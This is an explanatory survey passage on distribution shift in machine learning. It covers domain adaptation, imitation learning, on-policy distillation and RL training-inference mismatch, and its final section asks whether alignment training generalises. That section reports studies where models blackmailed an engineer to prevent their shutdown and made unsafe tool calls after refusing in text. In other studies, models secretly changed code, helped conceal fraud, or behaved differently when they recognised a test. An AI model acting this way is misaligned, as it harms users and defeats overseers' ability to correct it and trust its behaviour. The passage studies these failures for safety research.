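Forecasting a model's accuracy from its disagreement with another requires an assumption about how the two models' errors overlap. If both models are equally accurate and make errors independently, a disagreement rate of 18% implies that each is wrong 10% of the time. We can also plot the agreement of many pairs of models at A against their agreement at B, fit a line, and use it to convert source accuracy into target accuracy. This gives a good forecast if accuracy follows the same line as agreement. Neither approach would detect the errors of two models that both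 rely on the mark in the corner, because they would agree perfectly while being wrong about half of B's patients.

### Estimating the error by matching distributions

Amoukou, Albini and colleagues (2026), in *Entropic Projection Alignment*, reweight A's labelled examples until chosen statistics match B's, and use the weighted error as the forecast. Many sets of weights would achieve the match, so they take the one closest to equal weighting. If $\phi(x)$ lists the statistics for input $x$, these weights have the form

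$$w_i\propto e^{\langle\xi,\phi(x_i)\rangle},$$

where the vector $\xi$ has one number per statistic, and a quick calculation finds it. This avoids estimating the full density ratio. With age group as the only statistic, the method gives younger and older patients the familiar weights of 1/9 and 9, and forecasts the correct error rate of 23%.

The choice of statistics is critical. If half of A's values are −1 and half are 1, while half of B's are −2 and half are 2, both averages are 0 but the distributions have no values in common. In theory, the statistics should capture every way two candidate models could disagree, and the forecast can then be wrong by at most the joint error. In practice, the researchers divide each feature and the model's own predictions into ten bins and match the share of examples in every bin.

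The error forecasts were tested on tables of data about people, such as census and health records. They were off by about one percentage point on average when only the inputs shifted, and by three to six points when the proportion of each label changed too. In census data from different US states and years, the target error was sometimes 24 to 34 points higher than the source error. In those cases, the forecasts were off by 5.5 points, compared with 16 to 19 for rival methods. The tests did not include images or text, where it is much less clear which statistics to match.

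### Two tasks that no algorithm can tell apart

All of these methods can fail without warning, and *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves that no better algorithm could avoid this. The argument starts with reweighting.

Suppose each X-ray again yields one number, and A's values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Patients with values between 0.7 and 0.9 are healthy, and all others have pneumonia. The model must predict pneumonia below a single cut-off and health above it. The best cut-off at A is 0.7, with an error rate of 10%. B's values all lie between 0.9 and 1, and there are two possibilities for B's diagnoses.

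| Diagnoses at B | Error at B without weights | Error at B with weights |
|---|---|---|
| All have pneumonia | 100% | 0% |
| All are healthy | 0% | 100% |

Reweighting concentrates on A's patients above 0.9, who all have pneumonia, so the cut-off moves to 1. This succeeds completely in one case and fails completely in the other, even though the developer has the same labelled images from A and unlabelled images from B in both.

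If B's patients are all healthy, this is concept shift, which reweighting isn't designed to handle. The theorem therefore uses a version in which covariate shift holds. Suppose the values have three decimal places and that, above 0.9, A's patients have only odd last digits and B's only even ones. No value above 0.9 occurs at both hospitals, so the diagnoses can't conflict, and covariate shift holds whether B's patients are ill or healthy. Whatever cut-off an algorithm chooses, its error rates in the two cases add up to 100%, so in one of them it is wrong at least half the time.

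Real images come close to this situation. No two X-rays are identical pixel for pixel, so the assumption that identical images have identical diagnoses gives no information about any new patient.

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues consider three assumptions: covariate shift, a small divergence between the inputs, and a small joint error. In the example with odd and even digits, covariate shift holds and the joint error is small, but the divergence is large. In their reverse example, every patient at A has an odd last digit and no pneumonia, and every patient at B has an even last digit. The divergence is now tiny because no cut-off can do much to separate the two sets of values, but B's patients could still all be ill. Covariate shift and just one of the other assumptions are therefore not enough. A small divergence and a small joint error are enough together, even for ordinary training on the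 source, and covariate shift adds nothing to them. However, the joint error can't be estimated from unlabelled data.

Stronger assumptions remove the problem. If patients with nearly equal values must have the same diagnosis, B's even-numbered patients must have pneumonia like their odd-numbered neighbours at A, and reweighting is right. If there are only a few possible inputs, such as two age groups, and every kind of patient at B also appears at A, assuming covariate shift is enough to determine the diagnoses. Assuming label shift is also enough if the classes are distinguishable, and B's images can sometimes rule that assumption out. They do in the first example, because no mixture of A's ill and healthy patients would produce only values above 0.9.

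Adaptation may require a lot of data even under strong assumptions. Ben-David and Urner (2012) prove in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that under covariate shift, the total number of examples needed can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. They also identify settings in which unlabelled target data provably help, because most of the examples needed can be unlabelled ones from the target and the labelled source sample can stay small.

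### What a few target labels change

In the example with two possible hospitals, one diagnosis from B is enough to tell which of the two B is. Real cases are less clear-cut, but choosing between models still takes far fewer labels than training one. Suppose the developer has a model that relies on the lungs, with a 10% error rate at B, and another that relies on the mark from the portable machine, with a 50% error rate. On 20 randomly chosen X-rays with diagnoses, the lung model would make fewer errors more than 99% of the time, whereas unlabelled images could not guarantee the right choice, however many there were.

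Labelled images can also help training more than unlabelled ones. When Englert and colleagues trained on three synthetic datasets, adding unlabelled street scenes raised the score from 79.7 to 81.5, whereas fine-tuning on 186 labelled scenes raised it to 83.0. The unlabelled scenes were still useful when some labels were available, since using both gave 85.1. Training on all the target labels, sixteen times as many, gave the same score.

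Labelled target data has the greatest advantage over unlabelled data when more than the inputs has changed. Amoukou and colleagues compared their reweighting with further training on an equally large set of labelled target examples. For moderately harmful shifts in the inputs alone, reweighting improved the model's performance by 10.7%, and training on the labelled examples improved it by 11.9%. When the label proportions had also shifted, the improvements in the most severe cases were 6.2% and 49.7%, respectively. Hospital B would therefore benefit from having a radiologist diagnose a few dozen randomly chosen X-rays before choosing an adaptation method.

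## What if the model's own outputs determine what it meets?

The X-rays that reach hospital B don't depend on the model that reads them, so the target distribution stays fixed during training. But when a model writes a letter or steers a robot, each output affects the next input. If the model names the wrong drug in the second line of a discharge letter, it has to write the rest of the letter with that error in its input. The target distribution then depends on the model, so every update to the model changes it.

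### How errors compound

Imitation learning trains a model to copy an expert's action in each situation, or state. The training data contain only states that the expert reached, so an error may take the model to a state outside the data, where it is more likely to err again. This is a form of covariate shift, because the model meets different states from those in training while the right action in each state stays the same.

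*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the classical bound. If the model's error rate on the states the expert reaches is $\epsilon$, and the loss at each of $T$ steps is between 0 and 1, then the model's expected total loss exceeds the expert's by at most $T^2\epsilon$. This is because an error can happen at any of $T$ steps and can increase the loss on up to $T$ steps. For 100 steps and an error rate of 0.001, the bound is 10.

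The table compares this bound with two simple cases. In one, every action after the first error is also wrong. In the other, the model recovers at the next step.

| Steps | Bound, $T^2\epsilon$ | Expected errors if it never recovers | Expected errors if it recovers at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.055 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 10 | 4.9 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 368 | 1 |

At 100 steps, the bound is about twice the number of errors a model would make if it never recovered from a mistake. At 1,000 steps, the bound is useless because it exceeds 1,000, the most errors any model could make.

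### Labelling the states the model reaches

Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. Train a model on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the model act, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, retrain, and return to step 2.

If a model has an error rate of $\epsilon$ on the states it reaches itself, its extra cost over $T$ steps is at most $uT\epsilon$, where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The proof starts with the expert acting at every step, then hands steps over to the model one at a time. Each handover adds at most $u$ when the model and expert disagree, which happens with average probability $\epsilon$.

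With $u=1$, the bound for 100 steps and an error rate of 0.001 is 0.1, a hundred times lower than the earlier bound. If one wrong action can ruin the whole run, $u$ may be as high as 100, and the bound is 10 again. The error rates in the two bounds are also measured on different states, so a model with an error rate of 0.001 on the expert's states may have a higher one on the states its own actions lead to.

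Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game in which a kart could fall off the track. A linear model learned to copy a person's steering from the screen. More demonstration laps did not reduce falls, because the laps were similar and rarely showed how to recover. After 15 rounds of DAgger, with about 1,000 examples in each, the kart no longer fell off.

The DAgger experiments showed a similar problem in Super Mario Bros. The expert always jumped well before an obstacle, so a model trained only on the expert's play often got stuck against one. DAgger collected examples from those positions, and the model learned to get free.

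### When plain imitation is enough

DAgger needs an expert who is available throughout training, which may be expensive. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, prove that plain imitation can avoid the quadratic growth under four conditions:

- The expert always takes the same action in the same state.
- Some setting of the model's parameters copies the expert exactly.
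- The model uses the same parameters at every step.
- Training minimises the log loss, as language models do.

After $n$ demonstrations, the model's total reward then falls short of the expert's, with probability at least $1-\delta$, by at most

$$\frac{8R\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

where $R$ is the largest possible total reward and $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate models. If each step can earn up to 1, then $R=T$ and the bound grows linearly.

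This is consistent with the earlier bound, which takes the error rate per step as given. The older analysis could only show that this rate falls like $1/n$, however long the demonstrations are. Under the four conditions, the chance of any error in a whole run falls like $1/n$. The model and the expert are in the same states until they first disagree, so this chance is the same whichever of them is acting. A run without a disagreement loses nothing, and a run with one loses at most $R$. Longer demonstrations therefore lower the error rate per step, which offsets the greater loss each error can cause.

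In that setting, asking the expert more questions cannot, in general, improve the bound by more than a constant factor. If the expert acts partly at random, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of the number of steps, and DAgger doesn't help in the worst case. If no available model can copy the expert exactly, the remaining error can also compound.

Foster and colleagues varied the length of several tasks while keeping the maximum reward fixed. Longer runs did not noticeably increase the imitator's shortfall for a simulated walker or an Atari game. The shortfall grew in a task of closing brackets in the right order, apparently because longer sequences required a more complex expert. Each imitator had the same architecture as its expert, so a perfect copy was possible. The linear model in the racing game probably could not have copied its human driver exactly,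 which may be why extra demonstrations didn't help there.

### Learning from a teacher's corrections

Language models often violate two of the four conditions. In distillation, a small model (the student) learns to imitate a larger one (the teacher), but the teacher usually picks its tokens at random from a distribution, and the student may be too small to match that distribution. *On-policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023) therefore adapts the idea behind DAgger. The student writes a response, and the teacher's next-token probabilities at every point in that response serve as the labels.

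The usual measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\text{KL}(P\|Q)=\sum P\ln(P/Q)$, which is zero when two distributions are the same. A common version of on-policy distillation minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\text{student}}\Big[\sum_t\text{KL}(p_t\,\|\,q_t)\Big],$$

where $p_t$ and $q_t$ are the student's and the teacher's distributions for token $t$, given what the student has written so far. If the student gives its chosen token a probability of 50% and the teacher gives it 5%, the penalty for that token is $\ln10$, or about 2.3.

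Agarwal and colleagues used students with 77 million to 800 million parameters and a teacher with about 3 billion. All of them had already learned the task through ordinary fine-tuning. On average, on-policy distillation improved the students 2.1 times as much as standard distillation did on summarisation, 1.7 times as much on translation and 1.9 times as much on arithmetic.

Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* notes that reinforcement learning also trains on the model's own outputs, but typically gives one score per response, whereas on-policy distillation gives one per token. The article cites results from the developers of Qwen3, a family of open models, who started with a student that scored 55.0% on a mathematics competition. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU-hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800. The comparison excludes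 the compute used to produce the teacher, so the saving applies only to developers who already have one.

In its own experiment, Thinking Machines Lab raised a student model from 60% to 70% on the same competition. It estimates that this took 9 to 30 times less compute than further training on the teacher's text would have. The lower figure applies if that text already exists. The estimate extrapolates from 400,000 prompts to 2 million. The company also sells a service for training models, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

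### When a better teacher doesn't help

A higher-scoring teacher doesn't always produce a better student. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter student with each of two teachers. The first was a copy of the student trained further with reinforcement learning, and the student closed more than 80% of the gap between them. The second had 7 billion parameters and scored slightly higher than the first, but the student did not improve at all with it.

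The larger teacher came from the same training process as the student, without the extra reinforcement learning, so Li and colleagues suggest that it had no new skills to pass on. They then used the copy with extra reinforcement learning as the student. Distilling from the 7-billion-parameter model erased the gains from that training, even though this teacher scored slightly higher than the student. The result was almost the same as distilling from the student's own earlier version. On-policy distillation seems to copy the teacher's way of working through a problem, whether or not that is an improvement.

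A student can also start too far from the teacher to benefit much from its corrections. When a student and teacher reasoned in very different ways, Li and colleagues got better results by first fine-tuning the student on 200,000 responses written by the teacher, which brought the student close enough for the corrections to help.

Long responses cause a subtler difficulty. DAgger assumes that the expert gives good labels in any state, but a teacher model may be unreliable on text unlike its own. Li and colleagues tested this by letting the teacher take over partway through the student's responses. When it took over after 1,000 tokens, its continuation was correct more often than the student's by 37 percentage points. After 16,000 tokens, the advantage was only 2 points. Some decline is inevitable, because a later takeover leaves less of the response to change. But training also became unstable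 when responses could be 10,000 or 15,000 tokens long, and in the longest runs the instability began at the ends of responses and spread towards the beginning. Limits of 3,000 and 7,000 tokens worked best.

### Why on-policy training forgets less

Training on a model's own outputs also seems to reduce forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains on answers from an outside source. They taught a 3-billion-parameter language model mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use as separate tasks, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model to pick up a can. Both methods used the same prompts, and reinforcement learning rewarded only success. Because the balance between learning and forgetting depends on the training settings, they trained dozens of models and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved.

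With reinforcement learning, performance on unrelated benchmarks hardly changed as the new skill improved. With supervised fine-tuning, it fell substantially, most sharply for mathematics.

A small example shows why this might happen. Suppose a model gives answer A 30% of the time, B 10% and C 60%, and both A and B are correct. If training discards the wrong answers and keeps the right ones in proportion, the model ends up at 75% A and 25% B. Its KL divergence from the original model is $\ln(1/0.4)$, about 0.9, the lowest possible for a model that is always right. Supervised fine-tuning on the outside source, if that source always answers B, moves the model to 100% B, with a divergence of $\ln 10$, about 2.3. Both models are always right, but the second has changed much more. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, reinforcement learning converges to the correct solution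 with the lowest divergence.

They then tested whether divergence predicts forgetting. They trained a small network to recognise digits and clothing, then trained it only on whether digits were odd or even, counting any digit of the right parity as correct. The network's divergence from the original on the new task, measured as $\text{KL}(\text{original}\,\|\,\text{new})$, explained 96% of the variation in how much it forgot about clothing. In the language models, divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting.

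Another experiment separately tested two features of reinforcement learning, its use of the model's own answers and its use of wrong answers as well as right ones. On the chemistry questions, two methods that used the model's own answers caused less forgetting than two that used outside answers. Whether a method also used wrong answers made little difference.

In the digit task, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated which correct labels would change the network least, and supervised fine-tuning on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. This suggests that the answers in the training data matter more than the algorithm. Shenfeld and colleagues did not test the largest models, and they don't know why a change on the new task disrupts old skills.

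The data also have to stay on-policy. When Thinking Machines Lab fine-tuned a model on a fixed set of its own responses, the model got worse at following instructions. This is probably because the noise in each batch changes the model a little, so the remaining responses no longer come from the current model.

On-policy distillation can repair some of the forgetting caused by fine-tuning. Thinking Machines Lab fine-tuned a model on a mixture of company documents and chat data. The model's score on questions about the documents rose from 18% to 36%, but its score for following instructions fell from 85% to 79%. The lab then distilled the original model into the fine-tuned one, using general prompts, and the scores rose to 41% and 83%. Hospital B could try the same with a model it had fine-tuned on discharge letters.

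### Two programs, two sets of probabilities

Even reinforcement learning that looks on-policy may not be. Developers usually generate responses with one program, which is built for speed, and compute gradients with another. Both load the same parameters, but they add numbers in different orders and round at each step, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. The gap is often larger in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, because a tiny rounding difference can change which parameters they use.

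Importance weights are the obvious correction. If the generating program gives token $t$ probability $q_t$ and the training program gives it $p_t$, the exact weight for a response of $T$ tokens is

$$w=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{p_t}{q_t}.$$

The weight is the product of the per-token ratios, so small differences compound. After 1,000 tokens, it is $1.01^{1000}$, or about 21,000, if every ratio is 1.01, and about 0.00004 if every ratio is 0.99.

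Real differences go in both directions and partly cancel. If the logarithms of the per-token ratios are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $s$, the weights of $T$-token responses have a second moment of $e^{Ts^2}$. With $s=0.03$ and 1,000 tokens, 1,000 weighted responses have an effective sample size of about 407. With 10,000 tokens, the second moment is about 8,100, so a single response could have most of the total weight.

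Many developers therefore weight each token separately by $k_t=p_t/q_t$. This corrects the probability of the token given the preceding text, but not the probability of that text. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Beyond Precision* that without any correction, the error in the gradient is at most proportional to $T^2$. As in imitation learning, the difference between the two distributions of text can grow with every token, and these differences add up over the response.

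### Truncating the weights

Even single-token weights can be extreme. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured them in a mixture-of-experts model in *Rethinking Training—Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, and their bound on the variance was more than twenty times higher with exact weights than with none. Developers therefore often clip $k_t$ at a cap $C$, which is called truncation. Masking goes further by dropping any token whose ratio is too large.

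A fixed cap treats likely and unlikely tokens differently. Let $d$ be the difference between the two programs' log-odds for a token, where the odds are $p/(1-p)$. Yu and colleagues show that

$$k_t=p_t+(1-p_t)\,e^{d}.$$

Suppose the programs' odds differ by a factor of 3. If $p_t$ is 0.1, the ratio is 2.8, but if $p_t$ is 0.99, it is only 1.02. A cap of 2 truncates the first ratio and does not change the second, although the programs disagree equally in both cases. The measured spread of $d$ was nearly the same for likely and unlikely tokens, so a disagreement of a given size is about equally unusual for both.

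Their method, calibrated importance sampling, therefore limits $e^d$ to $1+c$ for a chosen constant $c$, which gives the weight

$$\min\{k_t,\;1+c\,(1-p_t)\}.$$

With $c=1$, the caps in the example are 1.9 and 1.01, so the method truncates both weights. For extremely likely tokens, the cap becomes tighter than the precision of the stored probabilities, so Yu and colleagues never let $1-p_t$ fall below 0.005 in the formula. Removing this limit lowered average accuracy from 34.8% to 29.0%. The method with the limit had the highest average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks on all three mixture-of-experts models they tested.

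### Lowering the learning rate

Zhang and colleagues argue that truncation often treats a symptom. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics, and its accuracy collapsed after about 300 steps, just as the mismatch between the programs rose sharply. Except for truncating each token's weight, the corrections they tried only delayed the collapse and made it more complete.

Cutting the learning rate to a tenth kept the mismatch low for much longer, which would be surprising if the mismatch were just constant rounding noise. They suggest that large, noisy updates push the model into regions where small numerical differences have larger effects. But a low rate throughout would slow early progress, so they looked for a warning sign.

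The average response roughly tripled in length around step 100. Under their bound, tripling the length can increase the gradient error ninefold. Their schedule keeps the initial learning rate until about 1.8 times the step at which the length jumps, then halves it at regular intervals until it reaches a tenth of its starting value. In models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, the schedule prevented the collapse and raised the best accuracy. They chose the factor of 1.8 from experiments on these similar models, so other developers may need a different one.

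### Matching the correction to the cause

The best correction also depends on where the mismatch comes from. To save time, many developers let the generating program keep old parameters while training continues, which adds a second kind of mismatch. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two by calculating what the training program would have given each token with the old parameters, $p_t^{\text{old}}$:

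$$\ln\frac{p_t}{q_t}=\ln\frac{p_t}{p_t^{\text{old}}}+\ln\frac{p_t^{\text{old}}}{q_t}.$$

The first term is the lag from outdated parameters, and the second is the numerical difference between the programs.

They trained a 600-million-parameter model on arithmetic puzzles for 40 steps. In one set of runs, the program that generated the responses stored the model's parameters at low precision. In another, it used the initial parameters throughout. The table includes score centring, which subtracts the average gradient over the possible next tokens. That average is zero when the tokens come from the model being trained, but not when they come from another distribution. If it isn't subtracted, it pulls the model towards that other distribution where the response so far is likely to score better than average, and away from it where the response is likely to score worse.

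| Correction | Accuracy, low precision | Accuracy, outdated parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% |
| Truncated weights | 43.2% | 20.9% |
| Score centring | 46.5% | 12.2% |
| Both | 46.0% | 32.0% |

Training without a mismatch reached 46.5%, so score centring was enough to correct for low precision. No correction came close to that figure when the parameters were outdated. The effect of lag compounds, because a biased update moves the model further from the old parameters, which makes the next update more biased.

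In a larger model, with 1.7 billion parameters, truncated weights began to fail at step 11, when their effective sample size fell below half the actual number of samples. Li and colleagues therefore propose a method that centres the numerical part, clips the lag and gives the generating program the current parameters whenever the effective sample size falls that low. In the larger model, this method prevented collapses that clipping alone did not prevent. In the smaller model, it reached 31.7%, no better than truncated weights combined with score centring.

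They found that the numerical difference stayed roughly constant during training, whereas Zhang and colleagues found that it grew. Run length may explain the disagreement, since 40 steps could be too few to show a change that Zhang and colleagues saw at around step 300.

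## Does alignment training carry over to situations it did not cover?

Hospital B might one day let its language model open patient records, send emails and order tests, as well as draft letters. The hospital would then want the model to follow the staff's intentions and avoid harm in every situation. Developers call training for this purpose alignment training, and behaviour that goes against those intentions misaligned.

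For alignment training, the target distribution is every situation the model will encounter in use, and developers cannot sample them all. People will make requests that no developer foresaw. Some situations are too rare to appear in a sample, and others are too dangerous to stage, such as giving a model control of real drug orders to see whether it would tamper with them. Alignment training therefore has to work in situations for which the developer has no examples, labelled or unlabelled.

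### Rare situations and average losses

Even when the training data include a rare situation, the average loss may hardly reflect how well a model handles it. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car trained to imitate human drivers. Suppose one moment in 100,000 involves a hazard in the road, and one model gives the human driver's swerve a probability of 99% while another gives it 50%. The second model's loss is higher by 0.68 at those moments, but by only 0.000007 on average. If it predicts ordinary steering even slightly better, it will have the lower average loss overall.

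Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua therefore replace the single loss with a collection of requirements. Each has its own loss $\ell$, its own distribution of examples $\mathcal D$ and a highest acceptable loss $\tau$. If the requirements come from a distribution $\mathcal T$, training should minimise the probability that the model $h$ violates one:

$$\mathbb{P}_{(\ell,\mathcal D,\tau)\sim\mathcal T}\big[\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal D}[\ell(h,x)]>\tau\big].$$

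Once the model meets a requirement, exceeding it can't make up for failing another. Alignment then becomes a question of whether meeting the requirements used in training generalises to the rest.

They also calculate how much testing it would take to answer that question for a finished model. They score each violation by squaring the amount by which the loss exceeds its limit. With their simplest method, estimating the gap between the training requirements and all requirements to within 0.1, with 95% confidence, takes 3,506 fresh requirements with ten examples of each, plus the same number of examples from the training requirements. The guarantee holds only if the fresh requirements are a random sample from $\mathcal T$. For a general-purpose model, developers have to write the requirements themselves, and they can't write them for situations they haven't thought of.

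### Refusing in words but not in actions

Developers did not cover the shift from chat to tool use well. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Anthropic trained Claude 4, nearly all of the company's harmlessness training environments were chats without tools. That had been enough while people mostly used its models for chat. But in fictional scenarios where Claude 4 worked as an agent, acting through tools, it sometimes blackmailed an engineer to prevent its own shutdown.

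Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for the misaligned behaviour. The harmlessness training might have accidentally rewarded it, or training for other skills might have encouraged it. The third possibility is that the safety training left a gap, so the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining to expect of an AI in a dramatic story. They think this gap is largely responsible. In one scenario, misaligned actions were much more common when the AI had a name other than Claude, which suggests that the safety training was tied to the Claude character. They also found that further reinforcement learning improved behaviour, but that experiment used only environments that target harmlessness, so it is weak evidence about training for other skills.

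Researchers outside the large companies have found a similar gap in open models. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) wrote versions of the same harmful requests for plain chat and for models with tools, such as a tool that retrieves patient records. For each model, they counted how many of the requests it had refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call.

| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Share of those that led to an unsafe tool call |
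|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% |

Command R's low figure overstates its safety, because it called a tool for only 11% of the harmful requests and every one of those calls was unsafe. The prompts in the versions with tools also named specific tools, so the wording may explain part of the gap. Explicit safety reminders in the model's instructions lowered the figure from 25% to 3% for Gemma, but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen.

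Gupta and colleagues also measured a pattern of internal activity associated with refusal. This activity was weaker when the models had tools in four of the five models, and weaker activity predicted unsafe tool calls in all five. Restoring the activity to its chat level prevented 13% to 90% of the unsafe calls, depending on the model, but mostly by stopping the model from using tools at all. The models therefore seem to carry over to tool use only part of what they learned about refusing in chat.

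A model can refuse a request in its text while carrying it out through a tool call in the same response. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) found such cases in all six models they tested. They counted 219 even when the instructions stressed safety.

In *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue that alignment training may not carry over because it has the same weakness as questionnaire-based safety tests. A typical test question tells the model that its developer will replace it tomorrow and asks whether it would secretly copy itself. An agent at work might have to infer the same fact from one email among others about lunch plans and a fire-safety policy, and it could do many things besides answer yes or no. The right decision is the same in both settings, so this resembles covariate shift in which the training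 data include few situations like those the agent will face.

### Training on reasons as well as actions

Anthropic first tried to close the gap by training on situations like the test. The test consisted of three honeypots, scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave, in this case by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude generate thousands of similar scenarios and kept the responses in which it resisted the temptation. Fine-tuning Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 of these responses, or 30 million tokens, lowered its rate of misaligned actions only from 22% to 15%.

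The model had already behaved well in 78% of cases, so its own good responses may have contained little that was new to it. Kutasov and colleagues next generated responses with extra instructions, such as to think carefully about the role of AI agents and to oppose deception, and removed the instructions before training. These responses discussed the ethics of the situation instead of just ignoring the temptation, and training on them lowered the rate of bad behavior to about 3%.

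They then tried data that looked quite different from the test. In the "difficult advice" set, the user faces a dilemma because they could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight. The model gives thoughtful advice but has no action to take itself.

| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Scenarios like the test, model's ordinary responses | 30 million | 15% |
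| Scenarios like the test, responses with better reasoning | about 29 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more data | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Difficult advice | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice set matched the results of the largest set of test-like scenarios while using 1/28 as many tokens. It also scored best overall on a broader automated assessment of misaligned behaviour.

Training on data unlike the test was not enough by itself to reduce misaligned actions much. In the last step of making the advice data, Claude rewrote each response to fit the relevant part of its constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes the character and values it wants Claude to have. Without that step, the rate of misaligned actions was 19%, barely lower than with no extra training.

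Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching the principles behind good behaviour can work better than demonstrating the behaviour alone. The experiments support this but don't isolate the effect of teaching principles. The instructions that improved the reasoning also included requests for honesty, openness and respect for rules, so the better responses may have differed in more than their explanations. The findings also come from a company studying its own models, mostly with its own tests.

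### Why training on the test can hide a wider fault

A low failure rate on a test is weaker evidence about a model's behavior in other situations if the developer has trained on situations like those in the test. Suppose a model has a general fault that appears in 20% of cases in each of 50 kinds of situation, and the developer tests only one kind. The test shows a 20% failure rate, which is accurate for all 50. If the developer then trains on that kind of situation and cures the fault only there, the test shows 0%, but the average across all 50 is still 19.6%, and the developer no longer has a test that reveals the fault.

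To test whether alignment training carries over to situations it did not cover, the developer has to hold back whole kinds of situation from training, as Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua recommend for requirements. Holding back only some scenarios of a kind used in training would not show this, just as a validation set from hospital A can't show how a model will do at hospital B.

Anthropic's results fit this account. Training on test-like scenarios reduced misaligned actions in the honeypots, but did not reduce misalignment on the held-out measures in Anthropic's automated assessment. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such scenarios, had a blackmail rate near zero. But in situations far from its training data, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the Claude 4.6 models, which were not trained on them. These models also differ in other ways, so the controlled comparison with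 the advice set is better evidence.

Kutasov and colleagues still consider it sensible to train directly on a narrow problem, such as one trick for getting round a model's safeguards, where the test covers nearly all of it. They also point out that trying many versions of a dataset was an important part of their work. Developers who choose among such versions by honeypot score can overfit to the honeypots without training on them, which makes the broader assessment more informative.

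New tests continue to find new failures. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, note Anthropic's substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. But in other scenarios, they found models from several companies misbehaving in different ways, including secretly changing code and helping a user conceal fraud. The researchers were looking for failures, so their figures don't show how common these would be in ordinary use. Models also often recognise when they are being tested, so they may behave differently in deployment.

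### Broader training data

If developers can't sample the target distribution, they can at least make the training data more varied. Kutasov and colleagues took chat environments in which users make harmful requests and added tool descriptions and longer, more varied instructions. They kept the users' requests the same, and the tools were never useful for them. Behaviour in the honeypots improved faster during reinforcement learning with these environments than with the plain chats. The difference was small but significant.

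*Broadening the training set for alignment* describes two ways to broaden alignment training. Developers can vary the decisions a model faces, for example by including arguments that it should escape its developer's control, or they can vary details that should make no difference, such as the length and setting of a conversation. The essay compares alignment to recognising forks. A network that has seen forks with three and five tines will probably recognise one with four, may struggle with six, and could easily fail on a wooden fork with two tines seen from below. The essay also warns, based on argument rather than experiment, that broader training could give false confidence. If most of a model's training rewards seeking power, a final stage that teaches it to call itself a harmless assistant may stop working once the model reasons carefully about its own goals.

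To choose varied training data well, a developer needs to know which situations the model represents as similar. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) studies models that misbehave broadly after training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code. The further a prompt was from the training prompts in the model's internal representations before this training, the less the training affected the response. This relationship was strong in all twelve settings tested.

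A model's internal activity predicts how training on one value will affect another much better than the values' written descriptions do. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, trained four open models on one value at a time, using 49 values from Anthropic's constitution, and measured how the models' adherence to 66 values changed. The similarity of two values' written descriptions had a correlation of only 0.05 with how much training on one changed adherence to the other. The similarity of the model's internal activity when it applied the two values had a correlation of 0.45. That is still too weak for a reliable forecast, but developers can calculate this similarity before training.

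These results are similar to those of the searches for useful training text, where a matching language or topic was a poor sign that an example would help. They may also help explain why the advice set worked. The model may represent advising someone not to evade oversight and declining to evade it similarly, although one is a conversation and the other a series of tool calls. Kutasov and colleagues do not report measuring this similarity.

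### Explaining the values before demonstrating them

A model can also learn the reasons for its intended behaviour before it is fine-tuned on examples of that behaviour. Midtraining for capabilities gives fine-tuning a better starting point, and in *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to values. They first train a model on synthetic documents that discuss and explain its model spec, a document that, like a constitution, sets out how the model should behave. They then fine-tune the model on conversations that demonstrate the intended behaviour.

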